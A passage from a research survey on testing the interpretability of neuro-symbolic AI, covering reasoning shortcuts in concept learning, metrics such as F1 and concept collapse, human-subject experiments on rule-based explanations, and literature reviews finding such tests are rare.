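A search for shortcuts can miss some if it assumes that a network never reads two different concepts as the same one. Most of the paper's theory considers only such one-to-one mappings, but many real shortcuts merge concepts, as in the car that calls pedestrians red lights. In the paper's version of a benchmark named MNIST-Half, a network must read the digits 0 to 4 so that 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The intended reading is the only one-to-one mapping that gets every sum right.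 A network can also get them all right by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, or by reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. Both of these readings merge digits, so a search restricted to one-to-one mappings would find no shortcuts. The paper's program can search with or without this restriction, and anyone who reports finding no shortcuts should say which search they used.

Takemura and colleagues also use symmetry to group valid solutions. A renaming of values is a symmetry of the rules if it turns every valid solution into another valid one, and two shortcuts that differ only by such a renaming are the same failure. Their definition applies one renaming to all the symbols at once, which makes sense for digits, because they all take values from the same list, but not for colours and shapes.

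*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) showed that this measure can't be applied as stated to four rsbench tasks in the paper's evaluation. In one of them, CLE4EVR, each object's colour and material have two possible values each, while its shape and size have three. The most direct workaround is to pad the shorter lists with dummy values until all have the same length. On this task, the padded measure classed 90.91 per cent of the pairs of valid solutions as unexplained by symmetry, while every version of the measure that Xu considers well defined gave 0 per cent. The padded result also changed with the order in which a configuration file listed the attributes, which has nothing to do with the rules.

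Padding causes these errors, and Xu describes an equally direct translation that avoids them. But the published definition doesn't specify a translation, so two careful researchers could apply it to the same benchmark and reach opposite conclusions. Xu proposes giving each symbol its own renaming.

Xu also trained models on digit arithmetic and looked for cases in which they misread digits but still gave the right answer. All 94 cases occurred in multiplication by zero, because misreading the other digit doesn't change the answer (0 × 3 = 0 × 8). When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all the errors occurred in products of 7 instead. Theory had correctly predicted where the errors would occur, but it had also identified twelve other answers as ambiguous for this type of network, and none of them produced such an error. Finding out which of the possible errors a network has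 learned therefore requires examining the trained network.

### Comparing the concepts with labels

The most direct test compares the network's concepts with people's labels for the same images. Suppose testers label 1,000 street images for the car that reports pedestrians as red lights. The confusion matrix below uses invented numbers to show how often each true combination led to each report.

| True combination | Reported: neither | Red light only | Pedestrian only | Both |
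|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 550 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light only | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Concept accuracy is the share of concept values that match the labels. "Red light" is wrong for the 100 images with only a pedestrian, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. "Pedestrian" is wrong for all 150 images that show one, but its accuracy is still 85 per cent because most images have no pedestrian. The average is fairly high, at 87.5 per cent, even though the network never predicts a pedestrian.

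The F1 score is less forgiving. For each concept it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. "Red light" scores 700/800, or about 0.88, and "pedestrian" scores 0. The average is 0.44, which at least shows that something is badly wrong. The matrix then shows what it is, since every pedestrian ends up in the "red light only" column.

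rsbench also has a measure called concept collapse, the share of combinations that the network never reports. Here it is 0.5, because two of the four columns are empty. Collapse detects merged concepts but misses swapped ones. A car that reports every red light as a pedestrian and every pedestrian as a red light also stops correctly, and it has a collapse of 0 even though both concepts are wrong for 400 of the 1,000 images.

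Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) used these measures in *Right for the Right Reasons* to test a way of preventing shortcuts with very few labels. Their network turns each image into a point in an abstract space. The average position of a concept's labelled images is its prototype, and a new image probably shows the concept whose prototype is nearest. The probability of concept c is

exp(−d_c²) / Σ exp(−d_k²),

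where d_c is the distance to the prototype of c and the sum covers all the competing concepts. With two concepts at squared distances of 1 and 3, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. The network still learns from the rule on unlabelled images, but each adjustment now also depends on how close the image is to each prototype. In an ordinary hybrid, the unlabelled images teach the network only to satisfy the rule.

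The researchers tried this on three rsbench tasks. MNIST-EvenOdd uses digit sums but leaves out many pairs of digits, and Kand-Logic uses patterns of coloured shapes. For these two tasks, they labelled one image per concept. For BDD-OIA, which consists of real driving scenes, they labelled 126 images for 21 concepts each. The table shows the average concept F1 for ordinary DeepProbLog, DeepProbLog pretrained on the labelled images, and DeepProbLog with prototypes. For the first two tasks, the pretraining also used more than 150 altered copies of the labelled images.

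| Task | Ordinary | Pretrained | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kand-Logic | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The improvement on MNIST-EvenOdd, from 4 to 96 per cent, is large for only ten labelled images. On Kand-Logic the score rises from 25 to 94 per cent, but pretraining on the same labels achieves nearly as much, so most of that gain comes from the labels themselves. The method also needs a label for every concept. The Kand-Logic score fell to 65 per cent with one concept unlabelled and to 42 per cent with two.

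The driving result is much weaker. An F1 of 0.16 is twice the ordinary score, but the results varied by about 0.15 between runs, so the improvement may not be real. Collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35 on the same task, which means the network used many more combinations of concepts, but it still got most of the concepts wrong. Reporting only collapse would make the result look far better than it is. Few-label methods clearly work on simple images, but there is still little evidence that they work on street scenes.

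### Agreement with a particular person

Concept labels record what the annotators meant by a word, and a reader of the explanation may mean something else by it. An annotator might count someone waiting at the kerb as a pedestrian, and a driver might not. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato and colleagues therefore define interpretability relative to a specific person. Their example is the word "intraepithelial", which a doctor may need in an explanation but a patient probably won't understand.

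One account describes the relation between the network's concepts and a person's in causal terms. A scene has underlying factors, such as whether there is a red light and whether there is a pedestrian. These factors cause the image, and the network turns the image into concept values. To find out what a value means, a tester changes one factor, holds the others fixed and checks whether the value changes. Ordinary photographs may not be enough for this, because factors such as red lights and brake lights tend to occur together.

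A network's concepts are disentangled if each one responds to at most one factor. The paper's measure of leakage, which holds one factor fixed and changes the others, also shows departures from this. For a factor G and a concept M, it is

E_g [ max_h D( p(M | do(G = g)), p(M | do(G = g, others = h)) ) ].

Here "do" means that the tester forces a factor to take a value, and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. The formula takes the largest change in the concept that the other factors can cause while G stays fixed, and averages it over the values of G. If the result is 0, the other factors cannot affect the concept once G is fixed. In the car that merges pedestrians with red lights, adding a pedestrian to a scene without a red light changes "red light" from 0 to 1, so this concept is not disentangled.

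A person may still not understand a disentangled concept. For example, a value could depend only on the distance to the car ahead but be high for very short and very long distances and low in between. Nobody could read that value as "distance". The paper's stricter requirement, alignment, concerns whether a person's own names can carry over to the network's concepts. The paper illustrates this with a "name transfer game". Exchanging the names would solve the problem in the car that swaps its two concepts. In the car that merges them, the only accurate name for "red light" would be something like "reason to stop", which would be no use to the ambulance.

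This account explains why the same concepts can be clear to one user and misleading to another, which a single F1 score can't show. However, it is harder to turn into a routine test. Testers can easily change one factor at a time in a simulator, but for real streets they would need edited images or a large set of labelled ones, and they would also need to find out what the user means by each word.

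### Testing without labelled concepts

Most of these tests need labels for the concepts, but one attraction of neuro-symbolic systems is that developers can train them without such labels. A developer who has not labelled "pedestrian" in every image has no ready-made data for checking that concept. The benchmarks avoid this problem because their creators already know the concepts, so benchmark results are weak evidence of how often shortcuts occur in systems built without labels.

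Testing requires far fewer labels than training on fully labelled data. If a network never outputs "pedestrian", a few dozen labelled images of pedestrians will reveal the error. Developers who advertise readable concepts could usually label that many. Subtle or rare errors take more labels to find. Even if a network gets 100 randomly chosen pedestrian images right, its true error rate could still be about 3 per cent. Marconato and colleagues say that in the worst case, excluding every shortcut means labelling every combination of concepts, which soon becomes infeasible as the number of concepts grows.

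Another large AI model could supply the labels, but it may also apply the concepts incorrectly. Marra and colleagues warn that systems which take their concepts from pretrained models can inherit mismatches in meaning. People would therefore have to check a sample of the labels.

Developers can check concepts without labels by training several copies of a system from different starting points and comparing their concepts on the same images. If two copies choose the right action but disagree about whether there is a red light, at least one has a false concept. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut. A method called bears reduces this risk by pushing the copies towards different solutions, and 5 to 10 copies are usually enough. Where the copies disagree, the average of their outputs is uncertain, so users can see that they shouldn't trust that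 concept.

A single ordinary system rarely gives this warning. Suppose training doesn't settle whether the DeepProbLog car should label a man on a crossing a "red light" or a "pedestrian", and the car gives each a probability of 0.5. Because the system treats the concepts as independent, it gives "neither" a probability of 0.25, which lowers the probability of "stop" to 0.75. Training penalises this lower probability and rewards a network that reports "red light" with complete confidence. A high probability for a concept is therefore no evidence that its name is right.

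Systems that learn their rules as well as their concepts are even harder to check. A network could activate its "red light" concept when there is no red light, learn the rule "go if red light", and still make correct decisions. Comparing the concept with labels would reveal this error. But Marconato and colleagues report that a system can also have accurate concepts and the wrong rule, and still give the right outputs on its training data. Testers therefore also have to check the learned rules, using combinations of concepts that the training data left out.

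## Experiments with people

The people who rely on a system's explanations may be unable to use them, even if every concept and rule in the system is correct. Researchers can test this only through experiments with participants. Stan and colleagues found few such experiments in the research they reviewed, and these test several different abilities.

### Tasks that test understanding

Suppose a bank's system rejects anyone who has more than three loans, and anyone who has missed a payment and earns under 30,000. In a prediction task, participants read this rule and an application, then say what the system will decide. This tests whether they can apply the rule. As with fidelity, a participant who always answers "approved" scores well if the system approves almost everyone, so experimenters need a balanced set of applicants or, for comparison, a second group that never sees the rule.

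In another task, participants say what would change the decision. Suppose an applicant has four loans and a missed payment and earns 25,000. Participants can predict the rejection from the first half of the rule alone, but to say how this applicant could get approved, they have to notice that both halves apply. Paying off one loan is not enough, because the applicant would also have to earn more.

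In an error-finding task, the system makes some mistakes and participants try to spot them. For example, it might reject someone for having four loans when the file lists two. People who apply the rule perfectly can miss this mistake, because applying a rule doesn't require questioning its inputs. Of these tasks, error-finding is probably the closest to what auditors and safety engineers need explanations for.

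Experimenters can also test what participants have learned from an explanation by letting them study it briefly and then asking them to judge new cases from memory. The experimenters usually score the answers against the correct ones rather than the system's, so someone who had learned a faulty rule perfectly would score poorly.

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Participants say how clear or convincing an explanation is, or which of two they prefer. Their answers measure plausibility and may predict whether people will accept a system, but they don't show that anyone can use the explanation. Experimenters often also record response times and confidence. These are most useful alongside accuracy, because a participant who answers quickly and confidently but gets it wrong has probably been misled.

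### Tables, trees and formulas

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared ways of writing down the same kind of model in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*. Participants answered questions using decision tables, decision trees, ordinary rules, or "oblique" rules, whose conditions use weighted sums of several inputs. They were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables, and afterwards voted them the easiest to use.

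A decision table sets out the combinations of conditions in a grid, so a reader only has to find the one that matches. This advantage probably shrinks as models grow. A full table for three yes-or-no conditions has eight entries, and one for ten has 1,024, although designers can often merge entries.

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested which kinds of complexity make rules hard to use. The tasks took place in invented worlds, such as one about aliens' food preferences, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted outputs, checked proposed outputs, and said whether a given change would alter the output. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined intermediate concepts, and how often conditions were repeated. New concepts slowed participants the most, followed by length and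 then repetition.

The number of rules and conditions alone can understate how much a reader has to learn. For example, a bank could shorten its rules by defining "overstretched" once and using the word in ten places. This would lower the count, but readers would have to remember a new concept. Many hybrid systems depend on intermediate concepts, so papers should report the number of concepts a reader has to learn alongside the usual measures of size.

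The choice between logical forms seems to matter less than theorists expected. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) translated explanations into several standard forms of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The explanations came from programs that made decisions about highway driving, emergency triage and a finger-counting game called chopsticks. How well people understood a formula depended on its subject, its size, and whether it negated whole groups of conditions, as in "not (a and b)". The formal properties that researchers usually associate with interpretability predicted understanding poorly. Results on driving rules therefore don't show that people will understand triage rules of the same form equally well.

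These studies all measured performance, whereas *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2020) examined plausibility. Crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) made about 3,000 judgements about which rules seemed more plausible. They showed no strong preference for shorter rules, and on some topics they slightly preferred longer ones.

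One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed description more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. "The applicant missed a payment and has four loans" can't be true of more people than "the applicant missed a payment", but the extra detail may make it seem more likely. A developer who chose rules by popularity could therefore end up with longer rules that cover fewer cases. The result doesn't show that longer rules are easier to understand, because people didn't have to use the rules to judge them.

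### Learning from a program

Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed a stricter standard in 1988. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises its three levels. A weak learner gets better at prediction as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner can also teach people what it has discovered so that they can use it. Many neuro-symbolic systems reach the second level by printing their rules, but only an experiment with people can show that a system reaches the third.

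Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) ran the first experiment of this kind, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning: Comprehensibility of Programs Learned with ILP*. Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns rules from examples and background definitions. The rules must imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. ILP systems don't contain a neural network, so the experiments test how readable the learned logic is without the added problem of misread images.

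The researchers defined comprehensibility by what people can do after reading a program. In the notation of their later papers, the effect of an explanation is

E = C_explained − C_unaided.

C_unaided is the average accuracy that people achieve on new cases after briefly studying only examples, and C_explained is the accuracy of people who have studied an explanation based on the learned program. The effect of the explanation is C_explained minus C_unaided. For example, if C_unaided is 60 per cent and C_explained is 75 per cent, the effect is 15 percentage points. The effect is beneficial if it is positive and harmful if it is negative, provided that a statistical test rules out chance as a likely cause.

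In one of the 2018 experiments, the learning system could invent helper concepts. A program that defines "grandparent" is shorter if it first defines "parent", but a system that invents this helper may call it something like "p1". How well people understood a program depended on its complexity and on whether it contained such anonymous names. In another experiment, participants couldn't work out a relational concept from examples alone, but they could apply the definition that Metagol, an ILP system, had learned from examples.

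That is good evidence that readable rules can teach people something. The benefit depends on the task, because the explanation could help only if people were unable to find the rule themselves.

### Explanations that helped and explanations that harmed

The same research group soon found that an accurate explanation can make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a winning strategy for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). They first tested university students, German middle-school pupils and crowd workers on the ordinary game and saw no consistent effect. They thought that the adults already knew the game too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

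The researchers then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Nine territories lie on three islands, and each territory contains one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

Their learning system, MIPlain, produced rules based on "pairs". A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, a player should create two pairs in one move and leave the opponent with none, because the opponent can then block only one. To win in three moves, the player should first create a single pair, which the opponent has to block, and must then be able to make the two-pair move.

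Participants answered 15 questions before training and 15 afterwards. Each set had five questions on positions winnable in one move, five in two moves and five in three. During training, everyone saw which moves were right. One group also received text and pictures, based on the learned rules, that explained why the right move worked and the wrong one didn't. The researchers recruited 90 crowd workers and analysed 58 with middling initial scores, 29 in each group.

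On two-move wins, the group with explanations did better than the group without (p = 0.028). On one-move wins, the explanations made no difference. On three-move wins, people did worse after receiving them (p = 0.005). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. A common correction for making three comparisons lowers the significance threshold for each from 0.05 to about 0.017. Only the harmful effect on three-move wins would meet that threshold.

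Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window". An explanation helps only if it is simple enough to learn and saves effort when people apply it. For the first condition, they estimate how many possible programs a learner would have to search through:

B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n).

Here n is the number of rules, m the number of rule templates, j the maximum number of conditions per template, and p the number of basic concepts. The Island Game has four templates with at most two conditions each and two basic concepts, so the formula simplifies to 32ⁿ. Two rules give 1,024 possible programs, and four give about a million. The three-move strategy has seven rules when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion possible programs.

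The researchers put the limit at two rules for crowd workers and four for university students, so the three-move strategy was too complex for both groups. But they estimated these limits from participants' own descriptions of their strategies in the same study, so the window fits the results partly because it is based on them. It needs a test on a new task with the limits fixed in advance.

The second condition concerns the symbols that people must keep in mind while applying a rule. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each square. The explanation for a one-move win amounts to "make the move that wins", and following it takes as much effort as solving the problem unaided. This could explain why the explanation showed no benefit, but the sample may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

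Some participants also described their strategies in writing. Those who clearly explained a move usually chose well. Among crowd workers who received no explanations, those who described one-move wins well chose the right move 89 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for those who described them poorly. Nobody wrote a good description of a three-move win.

Ai and colleagues report that explanations led to more good descriptions of two-move wins, but the evidence from crowd workers is only 2 good answers out of 37 with explanations and 1 out of 33 without. The student results look stronger, with 9 good answers out of 23 with explanations and 1 out of 9 without, but they come from only 13 students, four of whom received no explanations.

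### The order of teaching

Teaching a strategy in parts might help if long explanations overwhelm people. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with sorting. Participants saw pictures of fruit with hidden weights and used a balance to compare two at a time. In the merging task, they combined two ordered rows. In the sorting task, they put a mixed-up row in order. Merge sort, an efficient method, does this by merging short ordered rows into longer ones.

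Half the participants learned merging first and half learned sorting first. Within each half, some received explanations of merging based on rules that an ILP system had learned, and the others did not. The researchers recruited 124 crowd workers and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average, which left about 20 people in each of the four groups.

They scored each answer by rank correlation,

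ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of fruits and d is the difference between a fruit's position in the answer and its correct position. If a participant puts six fruits in the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5, the differences are 0, 0, 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 12, and the score is about 0.66. A completely reversed row would have a correlation of −1, but the researchers made negative values positive and halved them, on the assumption that the participant had forgotten which direction to use.

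People who learned merging first sorted significantly better (p = 0.001). Ai and colleagues argue that knowing how to merge shortens the program people need to discover for sorting. A simpler possible explanation is recent practice. Every group took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had worked on merging since they practised sorting. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't rule out such order effects.

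The explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting. The researchers had predicted no benefit for merging, because the learned rules were no easier to carry out than the obvious method, and they counted this result as confirmation. It is weak support for the prediction, because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. With about 40 people on each side of the comparison, it had a good chance of detecting only a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more.

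Ai and colleagues also compared the order in which people weighed the fruits with 24 versions of known sorting algorithms. Among the 20 people who learned merging first with explanations, the number who used something like quick sort, an efficient method, rose from 7 in practice to 13 in the test. Their quick-sort answers averaged 0.83 and their other answers 0.73. The researchers conclude that explanations and the right order together led people to a better strategy.

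The group that learned merging first without explanations makes this conclusion less convincing. The number using something like merge sort rose from 2 to 9 of its 20 members. The group's merge-sort answers averaged 0.87 and its other answers 0.83. Weighting the published figures by how often people used each strategy gives an overall average of about 0.83 without explanations and 0.75 with them. That difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think the explanations improved sorting.

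### When language models write the explanations

In these earlier experiments, experts wrote templates for turning logic into English or adjusted the translations by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this step with large language models. Hopper, an ILP system, learned to choose the most useful test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Two language models described each part of the learned program in plain English, and another combined the descriptions into an explanation. Language models then rated the explanations, and human experts chose from the highest-rated.

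The strategy is to split the candidate faults as evenly as possible. Suppose any one of eight components could be faulty. A test that divides them into two groups of four gives one bit of information and leaves four candidates whatever the result. A test that divides them into two and six gives 0.81 bits on average, and one that divides them into one and seven gives 0.54. The researchers scored participants by how much information their chosen test would give, relative to the best available test.

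After training on circuits, participants answered questions about circuits, about blocked water pipes, and about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three, so the pipe and list questions tested whether people could transfer what they had learned. The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed results from 144. Of these, 40 learned from feedback alone, 62 also received explanations from the language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts.

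The main analysis, which the researchers had specified before the experiment, found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three subjects. They then looked at subgroups. Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those with expert explanations outperformed both other groups on circuits by about one standard deviation. Those with language-model explanations did no better than those with no explanations.

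This suggests that short explanations help people who can already follow the task, but it is only a lead for future research. The researchers chose the subgroups after finding no overall effect, and a single question is a noisy measure of ability. They also divided people by reading time and questions by difficulty, which increased the likelihood of finding an effect by chance.

The language-model judges rated the automated explanations higher than the handmade templates from the Island Game and sorting studies, by a wide statistical margin, and criticised the templates for lacking context and depth. But in the new experiment, people who read the automated explanations learned no more than people who read none.

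Ai and colleagues think the judging models gave detailed explanations higher ratings and didn't mark down those that took more effort to read than the task required. The experts checked the highly rated explanations for one part of the training and found that some ignored the structure of the circuit, a critical error. Two of the three judging models had also written some of the explanations.

### Ratings collected by a method's authors

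Human ratings raise related problems, even when they agree with a computed score. In *Bridging Neural and Symbolic Representations with Transitional Dictionary Learning*, Cheng and Chin (2023) trained a network to divide images into reusable parts, which they regard as an early form of symbol. The parts of handwritten characters should be strokes, so they asked three annotators to judge whether the network's parts were strokes.

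The new method and three rivals each divided up the same 500 characters, giving 2,000 results. Annotators labelled each result "non-stroke", "unnatural", "acceptable" or "good". About 65 per cent of the rivals' results were labelled "non-stroke", while the new method did much better. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the rivals rely on networks trained to find visual features such as colours and edges, which don't separate the strokes of a character.

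Cheng and Chin also wanted to know whether two automatic scores could replace the annotators. The first measures how closely the parts from many images fall into a small number of groups:

score = 1 − (average distance from the nearest group) / (the same distance for random parts).

The second describes the shape of a part. It multiplies three values between 0 and 1, for being in one piece, having no holes and having a smooth outline. A part with values of 1 for being in one piece, 0.9 for having no holes and 0.8 for having a smooth outline scores 0.72.

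Cheng and Chin converted the annotators' answers into points (0, 1, 3 and 5), averaged the points for each of ten models, and compared the averages with the two automatic scores. Both automatic scores rose with the human ratings, and Cheng and Chin call them reliable predictors of interpretability.

Six of the ten models were extras whose training the researchers had stopped early to get a wide range of scores. Models generally get better at everything as training continues, so many measures would rise along with the human ratings. A harder test would be to predict which of several finished methods people prefer. The developers also used the shape score as a reward in the last stage of training, which raised it from 68.0 to 77.6 per cent on the handwritten characters. Once a system has been trained to increase a score, that score may track people's judgements less well.

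The points scale also affects how the models rank. If a quarter of a model's results are "good" and the rest "non-stroke", it averages 1.25 points, more than the 1 point for a model whose results are all "unnatural". With evenly spaced points from 0 to 3, the first model would average only 0.75 and rank lower. The annotators judged whether parts looked like strokes. They didn't predict what the network would do or use the parts for anything, so their ratings support the claim that the parts are plausible but don't test whether they are comprehensible.

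### Noticing a model's mistakes

People can also understand a model well and still fail to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features, such as the number of bathrooms. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same in every version.

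People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its advice more closely, and when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, they were worse at correcting it than people who couldn't see the weights. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded and distracted them from the apartment's odd features.

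The model in these experiments wasn't neuro-symbolic, but it met every condition of the argument from design. It was small, its inputs had ordinary meanings, and people saw its real weights. If visible reasoning can distract people even under those conditions, developers of hybrid systems can't assume that a trace will help users catch errors. They need to test this on a task where the system is sometimes wrong.

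### From games to neuro-symbolic systems

Most of these experiments used small problems and crowd workers or students, who spent a short time on a subject they had no stake in. Results may differ for a doctor who uses the same system every day. In the Island Game study, university students could describe longer strategies than crowd workers could, which suggests that the choice of participants matters. Experts might cope with more rules, but they might also object to a rule that conflicts with their training. The game couldn't test this because its islands were invented, so no participant had relevant training.

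In both the Island Game and sorting studies, Ai and colleagues excluded about a third of participants because their initial scores were unusually high or low. The scores came from tests taken before any explanations, so the exclusions shouldn't favour one group over another. But the results therefore describe average performers, and people who struggle may most need a good explanation.

A larger gap is that these experiments used only correct symbols. The screen showed the game board accurately, and each apartment had the listed number of bathrooms. In a hybrid system, the symbols may be wrong, and ordinary prediction tasks may not reveal the error.

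The car that reports every pedestrian as a red light shows how this could happen. Suppose participants see the 1,000 labelled street images from the earlier example, along with the rule "stop if red light or pedestrian", and predict what the car will do. They can get all 1,000 right from the images, because the car stops for pedestrians anyway. They can do the same if the screen shows the car's concept values, because the car follows those values. Both versions of the experiment would give a perfect score to a system that never recognises a pedestrian.

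The result changes if the experimenters put the same network in the ambulance, which may pass red lights but must stop for people. Participants who look at the images will expect the ambulance to stop for the 150 that show a pedestrian, but it will drive on every time. Experiments on hybrid systems should therefore include cases where a false concept would change the output. Participants should predict what the system will do and also judge whether its stated reason is true of the image.

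## What surveys of published papers show about who tests the claims

Several literature reviews have found that tests of interpretability are uncommon for neuro-symbolic systems, especially tests with people, but the reviews include few numbers. The two most relevant are by Michel--Delétie and Sarker, who covered 54 papers from 2021 and 2022, and by Stan and colleagues, who covered the 273 studies mentioned earlier.

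### How the reviewers chose their papers

Michel--Delétie and Sarker began with more than 10,000 papers from eight AI conferences. They searched the titles for words such as "logic", "rule" and "concept", then searched the matching papers for words such as "interpretable" and "trust". They also looked for repeated use of "symbol" in papers whose titles suggested a focus on trustworthiness. They included a paper only if its system actively used symbolic knowledge and trustworthiness was a central motivation. A system that only printed a graph as its explanation did not count as actively using symbolic knowledge.

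Michel--Delétie and Sarker left out many papers that treated interpretability as a welcome by-product and discussed it only briefly. This probably makes the field look better than it is, because researchers presumably have less reason to test interpretability when it is only a by-product.

Michel--Delétie and Sarker report 54 papers in the text, but their chart by year adds up to 55 and their chart by conference to 53. The discrepancy hardly affects the findings, though any percentage based on the total is approximate. In April 2026, the journal's website still listed the third version of their article as under review. In their cover letter, they regret that the article is no longer quite up to date and mainly blame delays in the reviewing process.

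The review by Stan and colleagues appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026. They collected 49,836 records from four databases. Removing duplicates and keeping only highly ranked journals and conferences left 3,749. A program then sorted these into 58 topics by the similarity of their titles, abstracts and keywords, and picked about one in seven, 535 in all. Within each topic, it ranked papers by

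score = 0.55 × diversity + 0.45 × centrality.

Centrality is how close a paper is to the average of its topic, and diversity is how much it differs from the most similar other paper on that topic. Both run from 0 to 1. A typical paper, with a centrality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.3, scores 0.57. A more unusual paper, with a centrality of 0.4 and a diversity of 0.8, scores 0.62 and ranks higher. After reading the full texts, the researchers kept 262 studies and added 11 that experts had suggested during peer review.

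This is a sensible way to map a field because it avoids reading nearly identical papers, but it is less suitable for estimating how common a practice is. If unusual papers are more or less likely than others to include experiments with people, the sample will over- or under-represent those experiments. Stan and colleagues checked that the selected papers resembled the others in publication year and in their emphasis on explainability and symbols. They did not compare how explanations were tested in the two groups, which would have meant reading many of the unselected papers.

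### How often papers report tests with people

Michel--Delétie and Sarker name five papers with user studies, or about 9 per cent of the 54 in their sample. They introduce the five only as "some papers", so the list may be incomplete. The systems in these papers diagnose illnesses through dialogue, detect fake news, fill gaps in a database of facts, explain the decisions of an autonomous agent, and add readable rules to a deep network. Michel--Delétie and Sarker also observe that user studies are not standardised. This makes results hard to compare across papers.

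Stan and colleagues describe human-subject studies as "scarce" but give no count. They state in their abstract that they coded every paper for its evaluation protocol. However, their description of the coding form has no separate entry for experiments with people, and the list of files released with the review does not include the evaluation coding. Anyone who wanted a percentage would probably have to go back to the 273 reviewed studies.

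The review by Stan and colleagues provides some indirect evidence in its ten tables of applications, which summarise 37 examples from healthcare to robotics and include a column for the reported evidence or impact. No entry mentions an experiment in which people used the explanations, and only two mention fidelity or faithfulness. Many describe the system as readable, as in "Interpretable cooperative strategies" for a system that controls several agents, or "Human-readable expressions triggering decisions" for one that classifies sentences.

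The table entries are only a few words long, so some of these papers may well contain tests that the tables omit. Three of the studies also appear twice. But a column meant for evidence often contains the claim instead, so it is hard for readers of the review to tell which systems were tested.

Reviews of narrower areas reach similar conclusions. *A Scoping Review of Neurosymbolic Reasoning over Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*, by Loesch, Dumontier and Celebi, concludes that researchers do not sufficiently evaluate explainability, logical correctness or robustness. The review, still a manuscript, covers systems that reason over knowledge graphs, which store facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", and ontologies, which define concepts and the relations between them.

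The usual tests in this area leave out explanations. For many systems, researchers hide some of the facts in a knowledge graph and check how highly the system ranks the missing ones among the possible answers. A system that ranks the correct answer first gets full marks whether it gives a good reason, a bad one or none. The benchmarks for ontologies mostly test logical inference and whether a program can handle large inputs. Loesch and colleagues find that the two kinds of evaluation are typically separate, and that no common framework exists for comparing systems across them.

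*Is neuro-symbolic AI meeting its promises in natural language processing?* (2022), an earlier review by Hamilton and colleagues, listed interpretability as one of the field's five promises, together with reasoning, handling unfamiliar data, learning from small amounts of data, and transfer to new subjects. According to Michel--Delétie and Sarker, the review also noted that it is hard to decide which papers are neuro-symbolic because the term is ambiguous. Reviewers who define the term differently will get different counts of tests, even from the same conferences.

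Most reviews sort systems by how they work or what they are for. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, is organised by task. This helps readers find a method, but it doesn't show what evidence supports each claim of interpretability.

### Readable by design, and mostly unchecked

Michel--Delétie and Sarker also looked at whether researchers test how well an explanation matches the system's actual decision-making. They report that this is "not often actually assessed", but again give no count. They add that evaluating the explanations usually requires understanding the method in depth.

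Their classification suggests why authors might skip this test. Excluding papers on rule learning, they class 24 of 34 papers as interpretable by design and eight as post-hoc. They question how much the post-hoc papers contribute to trustworthiness, because post-hoc explanations may misdescribe the system. An author who claims interpretability by design can argue that the explanation is part of the computation, so there is nothing to compare, but this argument doesn't cover the network that supplies the concepts.

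The other 16 papers use neural networks or other learning methods to produce logical rules or decision trees. Michel--Delétie and Sarker classify the whole group as "by design" because of the kind of method, and omit it from their detailed discussion to save space. With these papers included, roughly four in five of the interpretability papers count as interpretable by design. None of the five papers with user studies is in this group, although its main product, a readable rule set, would be fairly easy to show to participants.

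The four-in-five figure counts types of design. It does not measure the share of systems that people can understand, because training can leave a supposedly readable model unreadable, as Graf and Emami found.

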